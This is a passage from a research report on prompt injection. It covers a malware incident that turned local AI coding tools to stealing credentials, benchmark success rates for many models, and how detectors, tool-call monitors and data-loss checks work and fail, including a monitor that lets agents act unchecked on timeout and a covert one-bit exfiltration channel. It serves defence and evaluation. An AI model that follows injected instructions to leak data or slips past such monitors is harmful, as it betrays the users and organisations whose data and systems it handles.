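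According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), in August 2025 an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, to npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The code looked for AI tools that the victim had already installed, such as the command-line versions of Claude and Gemini, and prompted them to generate commands for stealing login details and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded at more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code.

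The prompts therefore came from malware already running on the victims' computers, and no assistant had to mistake the content of a document for an instruction. The attack resembles a direct injection in that the malware sent prompts in the user's place, but the malware could already run its own code and used the AI tool to help with the theft. The relevant defences are checks on software packages and limits on what a local AI tool can do without approval. Screening emails and web pages for hidden instructions would not have stopped the attack.

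The 90 cases also came from a single attack that spread through a popular package. They show how far one compromised package can reach, but they do not represent 90 separate decisions to attack a company's AI. CrowdStrike counted customers that were running the code, which may include some where no AI tool followed the attacker's instructions or nothing was stolen. But the figure leaves out victims that were not CrowdStrike customers.

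In the same report, CrowdStrike is much more cautious about injection through content. It says attackers have "begun experimenting" with it and gives one example, a phishing email with hidden text meant to confuse an AI system that sorts suspicious mail. It adds that such techniques have not yet worked consistently at scale. This fits the low count of prompt injections in OWASP's incident data.

### What the searches miss

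| Source | What it examined | What it found | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | Injections on 9,676 pages | Pages behind logins, unusual wording, other languages, images |
| Google | Several editions of Common Crawl | Malicious cases up 32% in three months | Most social media, unusual wording |
| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | Twelve published cases, and percentages without a total | Anything outside its telemetry |
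| Sewani | Live websites that matched a few phrases | Ten published cases | Injections without those phrases |
| Zhang and colleagues | 196,682 résumés from one company | Hidden text in 2,030, instructions in about 140 | Hidden text that the detector passed |
| CrowdStrike | Its customers' incidents | More than 90 customers running one malicious package | Other companies, and attacks nobody noticed |

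Most of these gaps make the counts too low. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, and a site can show its injection only to visitors that look like AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound for explicit injections in text and leave open how many others exist.

Searches for known phrases are most likely to miss careful attackers. The EchoLeak email, for example, never mentioned an AI, so a search for phrases that tell a model to drop its instructions would probably have missed it. Web searches are therefore best at finding pranks and crude attempts, which may partly explain why serious attacks make up a small share of their results.

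Private email is the largest gap in the data. Vendors that screen incoming material before their assistants read it could count what they block and publish a rate per million emails. That rate would still leave out messages that got through the screening, as EchoLeak's did.

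## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

Researchers who test a model plant every injection themselves and can check whether the model followed it, so their results don't depend on anyone noticing an attack. Success rates still vary widely. For Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, they ranged from 0% for a browser agent with all its safeguards on to 91% for a coding agent facing an attacker trained on the same test. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built from long office tasks, attacks on the six most resistant models succeeded in 2% to 15% of cases.

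### What a success rate measures

An attack success rate measures how often attackers reach their goal, such as leaking a private file. Testers set up scenarios, for example an agent sorting an inbox that contains a malicious email, and usually attack each one several times. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that worked, and the per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

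The success rate per attempt can be much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 includes a test of the previous model, Opus 4.8, as a browser agent. Injections succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, but with ten attempts per scenario, at least one succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios, or 63%.

The success rate also depends on whether the tester attacks the bare model or the whole product. Anthropic repeated the Opus 4.8 test with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, which checks incoming material and blocks dangerous actions. One attempt in 1,290 succeeded, or 0.08%. The agent runs in Claude Cowork, which always has some of these safeguards on, so customers cannot use the bare model that the 31.5% rate measures. A customer who leaves auto mode off probably faces a risk between the two figures.

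Success rates also depend on whether the attacker adapts. A fixed test uses the same attacks on every model, which makes models easy to compare, but a model that resists those attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. Adaptive attackers, who change their attacks after seeing how the defence reacts, have beaten defences that passed fixed tests. Many tests are only partly adaptive, because testers develop the attacks against older models and reuse them unchanged on newer ones.

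### Repeated attempts

Attackers seldom have to stop after one failure. The formula for incidents across several applications also works for repeated attempts. With a probability *q* of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − q)^n
```

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success (*q* = 0.5%), the chance of at least one success is 7% over 15 attempts and 63% over 200.

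Independence is only an approximation, so the table compares the formula with published results. The first four rows use figures from Anthropic's July card, and the last uses VentureBeat's account of an earlier card, from February 2026.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of at least one success | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
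| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, controlling a computer screen | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes every time because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. When Opus 5 controlled a screen, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. That was 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario, while none of the 200 attempts in each of the other 13 succeeded. An organisation cannot tell from the overall rate of 0.54% which kind of scenario its own assistant resembles.

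Real attempts also depend on each other in other ways. An attacker who learns from failures does better on later attempts, and one the security team notices may get no more chances. Copies of the same attack also tend to succeed or fail together. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, about five of the thousand assistants would obey the email. If they all run the same model with the same safeguards, probably either almost none or a great many would obey.

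### Browser agents with and without safeguards

Opus 5 resisted the browser attacks better than Opus 4.8 did. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and with auto mode on, none did. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attempts succeeded and explained that this holds only with auto mode on.

Even when none of *n* independent tests succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, or 2.3% for 129 scenarios. This limit applies only to attacks similar to the ones tested. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model, Anthropic explains that testers developed the browser attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then applied them to its successors. An earlier Anthropic test of its Chrome extension did use an adaptive attacker, which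 tried and combined many techniques known to work.

In September, Anthropic ran a version of the browser test with 110 scenarios. Fable 5.1 obeyed the injected instructions in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. One attack succeeded against the previous model, Fable 5, even with auto mode on. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low severity.

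More capable models are not always better at resisting attacks. In the July browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5, which belongs to a less capable range. Organisations also can't assume that a setting that helps in one product will help in another. Letting Opus 4.8 reason before it acted raised its failure rate as a browser agent from 17.8% to 31.5%, but lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding.

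### A coding agent against a trained attacker

Anthropic tests attacks on coding tasks with Shade, an automated attacker from the AI security testing company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios, then had it attack newer models 200 times in each one. In July, 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. In September, 2.68% succeeded, and at least one attempt worked in 27 of the 40 scenarios, up from 13.

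Opus 5 probably did not become weaker. The September tests included a safeguard against misuse that passes some requests, such as those that look like dangerous cybersecurity work, to an older model, Opus 4.8. In this test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the valid requests meant for Opus 5 and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.26% of attempts overall, but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

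A safeguard against one kind of harm had therefore made another more likely, and Anthropic says it is working on how these classifiers interact. Ordinary office work should trigger the switch much less often than a test full of attacks on software, but a malicious instruction may still reach a different model from the one a company pays for.

Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Its success rates on the same 40 scenarios were far higher:

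| Model, with reasoning on | Attempts that succeeded without injection checks | Attempts that succeeded with injection checks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The checks inspect material from tools before the model acts on it. They stopped most of the attacks that worked on Opus 5 but few of those that worked on Sonnet 5, so how much a safeguard helps depends on the model it protects. Even with the checks on, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

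All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 again came through the older model, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like dangerous cybersecurity work, and these may have included the strongest attacks.

Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test rather than a forecast, because Shade trained on the same scenarios it later attacked. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated failures may expose them. However, they can often subscribe to the same product and practise on their own account, where the victim's security team can't see them. They would still have to guess what the victim's files and settings look like. The 91% figure is therefore too high for an ordinary attack, but it is a useful warning of what a well-prepared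 one might achieve.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to make AI agents obey hidden instructions. It worked with several model developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to turn the results into a benchmark of indirect injection. The attacks try to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make an unauthorised payment. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked across several models, so the benchmark measures how well a model resists strong existing attacks that were not adapted to it.

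The July edition had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance with 15. The most resistant model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, with a 16.5% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose to 4.8%. Fable 5.1 did best, at 1.0%. Its failure rate was 4.1% in tasks that involved controlling a screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tasks that used other tools.

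OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on almost the same collection, with 1,810 attacks. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's July comparison. The increase suggests that the newer edition of the collection is harder, which would also explain most of the rise for Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 therefore resisted these attacks better than GPT-6 Astra did. The real gap may be even larger, because OpenAI submitted a version with safeguards, while Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to injection. But each developer published its own result and could choose which tests to publish.

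The benchmark leaves out tailored attacks by design. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions do worse on it, because participants wrote many of the attacks with those models in mind. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not in the competitions. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published rates are for attacks developed against other models. An attacker who targeted one of the reported models would probably succeed more often.

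### OpenAI's figures and GPT-Red

OpenAI trains its models to resist injections from GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, while still completing the user's legitimate task. In tests that also used GPT-Red, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6, a previous-generation model, already had low failure rates when the attack came directly from the user, but higher ones when it came through tools and outside content.

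A robustness of 99.79% means that 0.21% of attacks succeed, about one-eighteenth of the earlier 3.77%. At that rate, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 3% chance of success within 15 attempts and 34% within 200. The 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark is nearly three times the formula's 3%, even though the formula usually overestimates success. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red's style of attack, while Gray Swan's attacks came from human competitors. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker kept out of training, but OpenAI describes no such precaution for the injection tests. Gray Swan's benchmark is therefore the better guide to how well GPT-6 Astra would resist an unfamiliar attacker.

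OpenAI ran a test similar to indirect injection, but it classifies the test as one of unwanted communication between agents and reports it separately from its injection results. The test gave an agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where messages urged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra read and interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

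The two developers also differ in how much detail they publish. Anthropic gives rates per attempt and per scenario, separately for browsers, coding and screen control, with and without safeguards. OpenAI gives an average per query for its own test, so readers can't tell whether failures are spread thinly or concentrated in a few weak spots. Anthropic's extra detail includes figures that look worse, such as the 91%, but a company that publishes only an average may have similar weak spots.

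Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, in November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). PromptArmor has tested it alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models, and those results are the most convenient way to compare recent models from the three companies.

### FrontierBreach and long office tasks

PromptArmor argues that most tests are too simple to represent the work companies now give agents, and rely on attacks that no longer work on leading models. It built its FrontierBreach test from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional tasks. A typical task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. PromptArmor's software adds malicious instructions, based on attacks its researchers have found, to the material for each task. The attacker's aims include stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems.

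| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Published margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

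These are ten of the 22 models on the leaderboard. The average for the original 21, before PromptArmor added Gemini 4 Carbon, was 34.9%.

The margins of error are too wide to rank the best models reliably. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 could easily be due to chance, as could Gemini 4 Carbon's over Gemini 4 Argon. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are much too large to be due to chance.

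The true margins may be wider still. Every rate on the leaderboard matches a whole number of successes out of 210, such as 5 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 21 for Fable 5.2. The leaderboard is also labelled "k=5", which may mean PromptArmor ran 42 scenarios five times each. Repeated runs of one scenario tend to have the same outcome, so they add less information than new scenarios would. If they always had the same outcome, the margin for Fable 5.2 would be about nine points instead of four.

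The label could also refer to the number of attempts an attacker gets, which is how Gray Swan uses *k*. If PromptArmor does the same, Fable 5.2's 10.0% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of five attempts worked, and a single attempt would succeed less often.

PromptArmor sells services for managing AI risk, so high figures help its business. It also advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest success rates against leading models, which gives it a reason to prefer attacks that work. Choosing such attacks affects the measured success rates more than the ranking of the models. A 10% success rate for attacks chosen for their strength does not mean that one in ten malicious documents would succeed in an ordinary office.

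### Why the same model gets such different results

Opus 5 appears in all of these tests except OpenAI's:

| Test of Opus 5 | Source of the attacks | Safeguards against injection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agent, July | Professional testers | Auto mode | 0% of attempts |
| Browser agent, July | The same | None | 3.70% of attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | Public competitions | None | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
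| Gray Swan benchmark, September | A larger set from the competitions | None | 4.8% within 15 attempts |
| FrontierBreach | PromptArmor's research | Not stated on the leaderboard | 10.0% of test cases |
| Coding agent, September | The stronger Shade | Injection checks | 18.21% of attempts |
| Coding agent, September | The same | None | 90.93% of attempts |

Much of the gap between 0% and 10.0% probably comes from the safeguards. Auto mode is part of Anthropic's own products, so a company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 may not get the same protection, and its risk may be closer to that of the model without safeguards.

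The choice of attacks also affects the results. Anthropic reused attacks developed against an older model, while PromptArmor set out to collect attacks that still work on the newest ones. PromptArmor's tasks are also longer, and an agent that reads many files and takes many steps has more chances to encounter an instruction that seems to belong to the job. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, which limits how much the model reasons, whereas Anthropic used high effort in its September browser test.

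The last two rows differ from the others mainly because of the attacker's preparation. The stronger Shade attacker had practised on the test scenarios, which no other attacker in the table had done to the same degree.

The 0% and 91% figures both depend on more than Opus 5 itself, and comparisons between models also depend on more than the models. Fable 5.1 did much better than GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Fable 5.1's successor did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on FrontierBreach, though the difference was within the margin of error. A company that chose a model based on one of these rankings might have chosen differently after seeing the other.

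### What an organisation can infer

Test rates are not incident rates. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, the testers made sure that the agent always saw the injection, whereas many real injections never reach an assistant. If *m* is the number of injections that the assistant actually reads in a year, and *q* is the chance that each one works, the expected number of successes is:

```
m × q
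```

An assistant that read 1,000 injections a year at a success rate of 0.2% would obey about two of them. The surveys and searches show that most organisations don't know how many injections their assistants read (*m*), so they can't use a benchmark result to forecast how many will succeed. The success rate (*q*) also depends on who writes the injections. The crude ones on public web pages rarely work on leading models, but an attacker who has practised on the same product could succeed much more often than the benchmarks suggest.

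The most relevant test results for an organisation come from the set-up closest to its own. A coding test is a poor guide for a firm whose assistant reads email and calls a few tools, and so is a figure measured with a safeguard that the firm has turned off. Organisations also need to know which model will answer if the provider redirects a request. The success rate over many attempts matters more than the rate for one attempt when an outsider can try many times without anyone noticing, as with a public chatbot.

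Replacing an old model can reduce the risk considerably. On FrontierBreach, the rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. But a newer version isn't always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rate of 50.0%, compared with 31.4% for Kimi K3. Organisations should therefore repeat their tests whenever the model changes, including when the provider changes it.

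An organisation's own tests can also cover what no public benchmark includes, such as its system prompt, its document formats and the tools it has connected. The 3/*n* rule gives a rough idea of how many tests it needs. If 20 varied injections all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% (the rule's 15% is slightly too high for so few tests). To support a claim that fewer than 1% of such attacks would work, about 300 injections must all fail. These also need to be varied, because repeating one injection 300 times would show only how the assistant handles that text.

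## How do organisations detect prompt injection?

Even the most resistant models follow some injected instructions, so organisations also try to catch attacks before they do damage. They can inspect incoming mail and documents, the model's input, its answers, the agent's tool calls, and outgoing network traffic. Some checks apply fixed rules, but any check that has to recognise an injection can only estimate how likely one is. Microsoft (2025) describes detecting indirect injection with certainty as an open research problem.

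### Mail and documents on arrival

In July 2026 Microsoft began a public preview of injection screening in its email security product, Defender for Office 365. According to Microsoft's customer notice *MC1422060* (2026), Defender looks for text in emails that tries to make an assistant send out data, list its tools or reveal its system prompt. It treats such an email as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it before an assistant can process it. The screening is on by default for customers with Defender's Plan 2, which is part of the Microsoft 365 E5 licence. Microsoft planned a general release for early September but changed the timetable on 2 September (Microsoft, 2026).

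A mail filter cannot detect instructions on web pages or in files that don't arrive by email. It may also miss mail that an assistant can read but the licence doesn't cover. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that Copilot can read any shared mailbox the employee can access, such as a general enquiries address, and recommends a Plan 2 licence for every shared mailbox that receives outside mail. Microsoft also offers a rule that stops Copilot from using outside mail in its answers. This rule doesn't have to recognise an attack, and it covers messages that arrived before anyone switched it on.

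### The text that goes into the model

Prompt Shields is Microsoft's detector for companies that build their own AI applications on its cloud platform. Microsoft trains this classifier on known attacks in several languages and keeps updating it. According to Microsoft's technical page, it checks users' prompts for invented conversation turns, role play, encoded text and attempts to change the system's rules. In documents and tool results, it looks for commands to falsify information, take or delete data, commit fraud or spread malware. The operator decides whether Prompt Shields blocks a suspicious item or only records it.

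Prompt Shields checks only the points the operator selects. If an operator selects user input but not tool results, it won't check for injections on web pages that the agent fetches. Microsoft suggests that operators with too many false positives record suspected attacks instead of blocking them, or exempt trusted sources. Exemptions are risky because an attack can spread into trusted sources, as Måløy's did when it copied itself from a downloaded document into a company's own report.

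Google uses similar classifiers for Gemini in Workspace, its office suite. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), the classifiers check emails and files when an employee asks Gemini about them. Gemini leaves out any material that looks malicious and answers from the rest, or gives no answer if all of it looks malicious. The employee sees a notice when one of these defences has stopped an attack.

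Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google keeps its defences up to date. Staff reproduce each new attack and add it to a catalogue, and software generates variants of it. Google retrains its classifiers on some of the variants and tests them on others. Other checks use a language model, and engineers rewrite its instructions to handle the new attacks. When an attack needs a quick response, Google can block a fixed text pattern, which is faster than retraining.

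Pattern matching is fast and predictable, but *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that it caught at most 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections in three public collections of attacks. A trained classifier can recognise wording that is similar, but not identical, to its training examples. A second language model can also consider what a passage is meant to make the assistant do, but it is slower. In *PIShield* (2025), one small classifier took 0.012 seconds per check, while DataSentinel, a detector built on a language model, took 0.75 seconds.

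PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how researchers at Brave, a browser company, got past text filters with nearly invisible commands in screenshots. Anthropic's classifiers for its browser agent also scan images and interface elements.

### Answers, tool calls and outgoing traffic

Checks on the model's answer mostly look for ways to send data out. Gemini never displays images from outside addresses, so Google considers EchoLeak's image route "not applicable" to it. Gemini also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service rates as unsafe. These checks cannot catch a false summary, which needs no link or image. They must also run before the browser displays the answer, and Microsoft's check in the SearchLeak case ran too late.

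Organisations can check an agent's tool calls before they run. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no programming, can send each planned action to a separate monitoring system for approval. According to Microsoft, the monitor receives the user's prompt, the chat history, the tool's input values, and identifiers for the agent, the user and the organisation. It then has one second to allow or block the action. If it doesn't reply in time, the agent goes ahead. Agents therefore keep working when the monitor is down or overloaded, but their actions go unchecked. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, adds that customers must first configure their agents to share this data.

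Microsoft offers a similar check for some agents that run on employees' own computers, such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Microsoft says Defender scans the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each result afterwards. This works only with agents that let outside software step in at those moments.

A rule about what an agent may do can stop an attack whose wording no filter recognises. For example, an agent asked to summarise an email has no reason to send that email to a new address. Such rules are much less useful when the attacker asks for something the employee might also have wanted, such as a payment to a supplier, but with altered bank details.

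Monitoring outbound traffic is the last chance to stop data theft. Data loss prevention software looks for things like card numbers, confidential documents and unusual destinations. But the data stolen in EchoLeak left through an approved Microsoft service, and the data stolen in ShadowLeak left from OpenAI's servers without crossing the victim's network. Microsoft (2025) also describes a covert channel that sends no recognisable data. Injected instructions make the agent call a tool or not, depending on a secret, and an attacker who can see the effect of the call learns one bit of the secret each time.

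### How accurate are the detectors?

A detector can miss an attack or flag harmless material, which is called a false positive. Most detectors score each item and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, tested Prompt Shields and several competitors on 379 malicious and 121 harmless prompts for four invented applications, including a finance chatbot. Prompt Shields caught 36% of the attacks when given only the prompt, and 48% when also given the application's system prompt. It wrongly flagged 8 harmless prompts in the first test and 9 in the second, about 7% each time. Lakera's detector caught 50% and 71% of the attacks in the same two tests, with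 false positive rates of 6% and 14%.

These results are probably out of date, since Palit and Woods chose the products in 2024 and both companies have had time to improve them. Most of the prompts were the kind a user types into a chatbot, so the results are weak evidence about injections in documents. Thirty of the harmless prompts imitated attack techniques, which makes false positives more likely than in ordinary use. Google does not give a detection rate for Gemini's classifiers in either of its posts.

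More recent tests cover detectors that anyone can download. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 of them on the material an agent's detector has to screen. Liu took two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo (mostly office, travel and banking work) and τ-bench (customer service), and replayed the correct tool calls without a language model. Nobody had planted an attack, so every result was harmless. Liu then added injections, reran the calls and counted any result that changed as an attack. The tests also included BIPIA, an older collection of attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

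| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at the default threshold | Attacks caught in AgentDojo | Attacks caught in τ-bench | Attacks caught in BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

For the last three columns, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless items in that collection.

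PIGuard did best on BIPIA, but it would have been almost useless in AgentDojo. It gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. At its default threshold, it would have interrupted 60% of the AgentDojo tasks with no attack under way.

Liu traced this to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 items from BIPIA. The test used different BIPIA attacks, placed in the same kinds of text. The training data also included most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks it had been trained on and 56% of the others, so training on the sentences didn't help it detect them inside a tool result. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on material similar to the agent tasks, did best on both sets of them. Liu found no overlap between that material and the tasks.

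A company therefore can't rely on a published detection rate unless the test material resembles its own. False positive rates were much more consistent than detection rates across the two sets of agent tasks. A company can also easily measure its own false positive rate by running a detector on past tool results it knows are harmless.

Contracts are especially difficult for detectors because they are full of legitimate commands. Researchers at Ivo AI, a contract-review company, tested 11 detectors on 683 commercial contracts of their own and 510 public ones (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026, *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*). Two detectors flagged more than 90% of the researchers' own contracts and all of the public ones. Most of the detectors read a contract in chunks of 512 tokens, and one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole document. A detector that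 wrongly flagged only 1% of chunks would therefore flag about 40% of contracts with 50 chunks, assuming independent errors.

The detectors that rarely flagged clean contracts mostly missed attacks. The first version of ProtectAI's detector recognised three of four typical injections when given them alone, but flagged them only 2% of the time inside a contract. Heimann and colleagues wrote a simple filter of five text patterns, which caught two of the nine attack types and flagged two of the 1,193 clean contracts. None of the 11 detectors did better on both measures.

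Large language models did far better. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked every contract with an injection above the clean version of the same contract and flagged no clean ones. The false positive rates published for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.67% and 5.00%, equal 1 and 3 out of 60, which suggests that it was tested on samples of 60 contracts rather than the full collections. If the result for Opus also comes from 60 contracts, its true false positive rate could be as high as 5%.

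Harmless texts about security also cause false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) includes such texts, and two detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47% of them. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem, because many of these texts scored as high as real attacks. Detectors could easily flag a security team's emails about prompt injection.

All these tests used fixed attacks, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits.

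### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. The share of its alarms that are real also depends on how many of the documents are hostile:

```
share of alarms that are real = d·h / ( d·h + f·(1 − h) )

d = share of attacks caught (0.90)
f = share of harmless items flagged (0.01)
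h = share of items that are hostile
```

| Documents screened | Hostile | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The detector and the number of attacks are the same in both rows, and it misses ten attacks each time. In the larger collection, staff would have to check about 112 alarms to find one attack. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 800 hours. In the smaller collection, about half the alarms are real. A recruiter's résumés could resemble the smaller collection, since about 1% of those that Zhang and colleagues examined contained hidden text. On public web pages, the share of real alarms would be far lower than in the larger collection, because there are only about eight injections per million pages.

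Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *PromptShield* that a usable detector needs an extremely low false positive rate. With both detectors set to flag only 0.1% of harmless items, theirs caught 65% of attacks and Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 9%. In the collection of a million documents, a detector that caught 65% of attacks at this setting would raise 65 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. That is a tenth as many false alarms as before, but it misses 35 attacks instead of ten.

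An organisation can get more useful alarms by placing a detector where attacks make up a larger share of what it screens. Scanning the company's whole archive means looking for a few attacks in a huge amount of harmless text. It makes more sense to scan outside material that an assistant has just retrieved, especially when the assistant can also reach private data or send messages. Attackers write their emails to be retrieved, as EchoLeak's discoverers did, so attacks should be more common among retrieved emails than in the mailbox as a whole. Jacob and colleagues make a related point about model providers, whose detectors would also have to screen ordinary chats, almost none of which contain an injection.

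A second check on flagged items has much the same effect. If another detector with the same error rates rechecked the alarms from the million documents, and its errors were independent, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. In practice, detectors often misclassify the same text, so the second should work differently from the first. Heimann and colleagues had Haiku screen every contract and Opus recheck only those that Haiku flagged. The combination caught 90% of the attacks with no false positives, and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus on every contract.

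Broad screening can still be worthwhile if the response is automatic and easy to reverse, such as putting an email in quarantine. But a 1% false positive rate would hold back one in every hundred genuine messages. For agents, false alarms also build up over a task. An agent that reads 20 harmless tool results, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has an 18% chance of at least one interruption.

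### What an investigator needs to see

An alarm shows that some text looked suspicious. To find out whether the assistant obeyed it and what the attacker obtained, an investigator needs four kinds of record:

- the prompts and answers in the conversation
- the emails, files and web pages that the assistant retrieved, in the version it read
- the tool calls, with their inputs and results
- the identities of the user and the agent, and the account whose permissions the agent used

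In a direct injection, the user's account may lead investigators to the attacker, but in an indirect one it leads only to the victim. In Microsoft's example of instructions hidden in a SharePoint file, investigators also have to find out which file Copilot read and who could edit it.

Keeping these records conflicts with privacy. Employees ask assistants about their pay, health and colleagues, so a full log of prompts contains a lot of personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. But short retention periods can make late investigations impossible. CoSnitch remained unfixed for about eight months after Varonis reported it, so a company that deleted its prompts after 90 days could not have checked most of that period.

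A vendor that hosts the assistant decides which records its customers can see. A customer may get the prompt and the answer but not the full text the model read before answering. Some detection methods are available only to whoever runs the model. Microsoft's TaskTracker, for example, looks for injections in the model's internal activity rather than in text.

PYMNTS reports an account from Obsidian of a prompt injection that went unnoticed for weeks. It caused a large financial company's AI customer-service agent to leak account data, and the company later paid millions of dollars in fines. The account doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check it.

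### How many organisations have detection tools?

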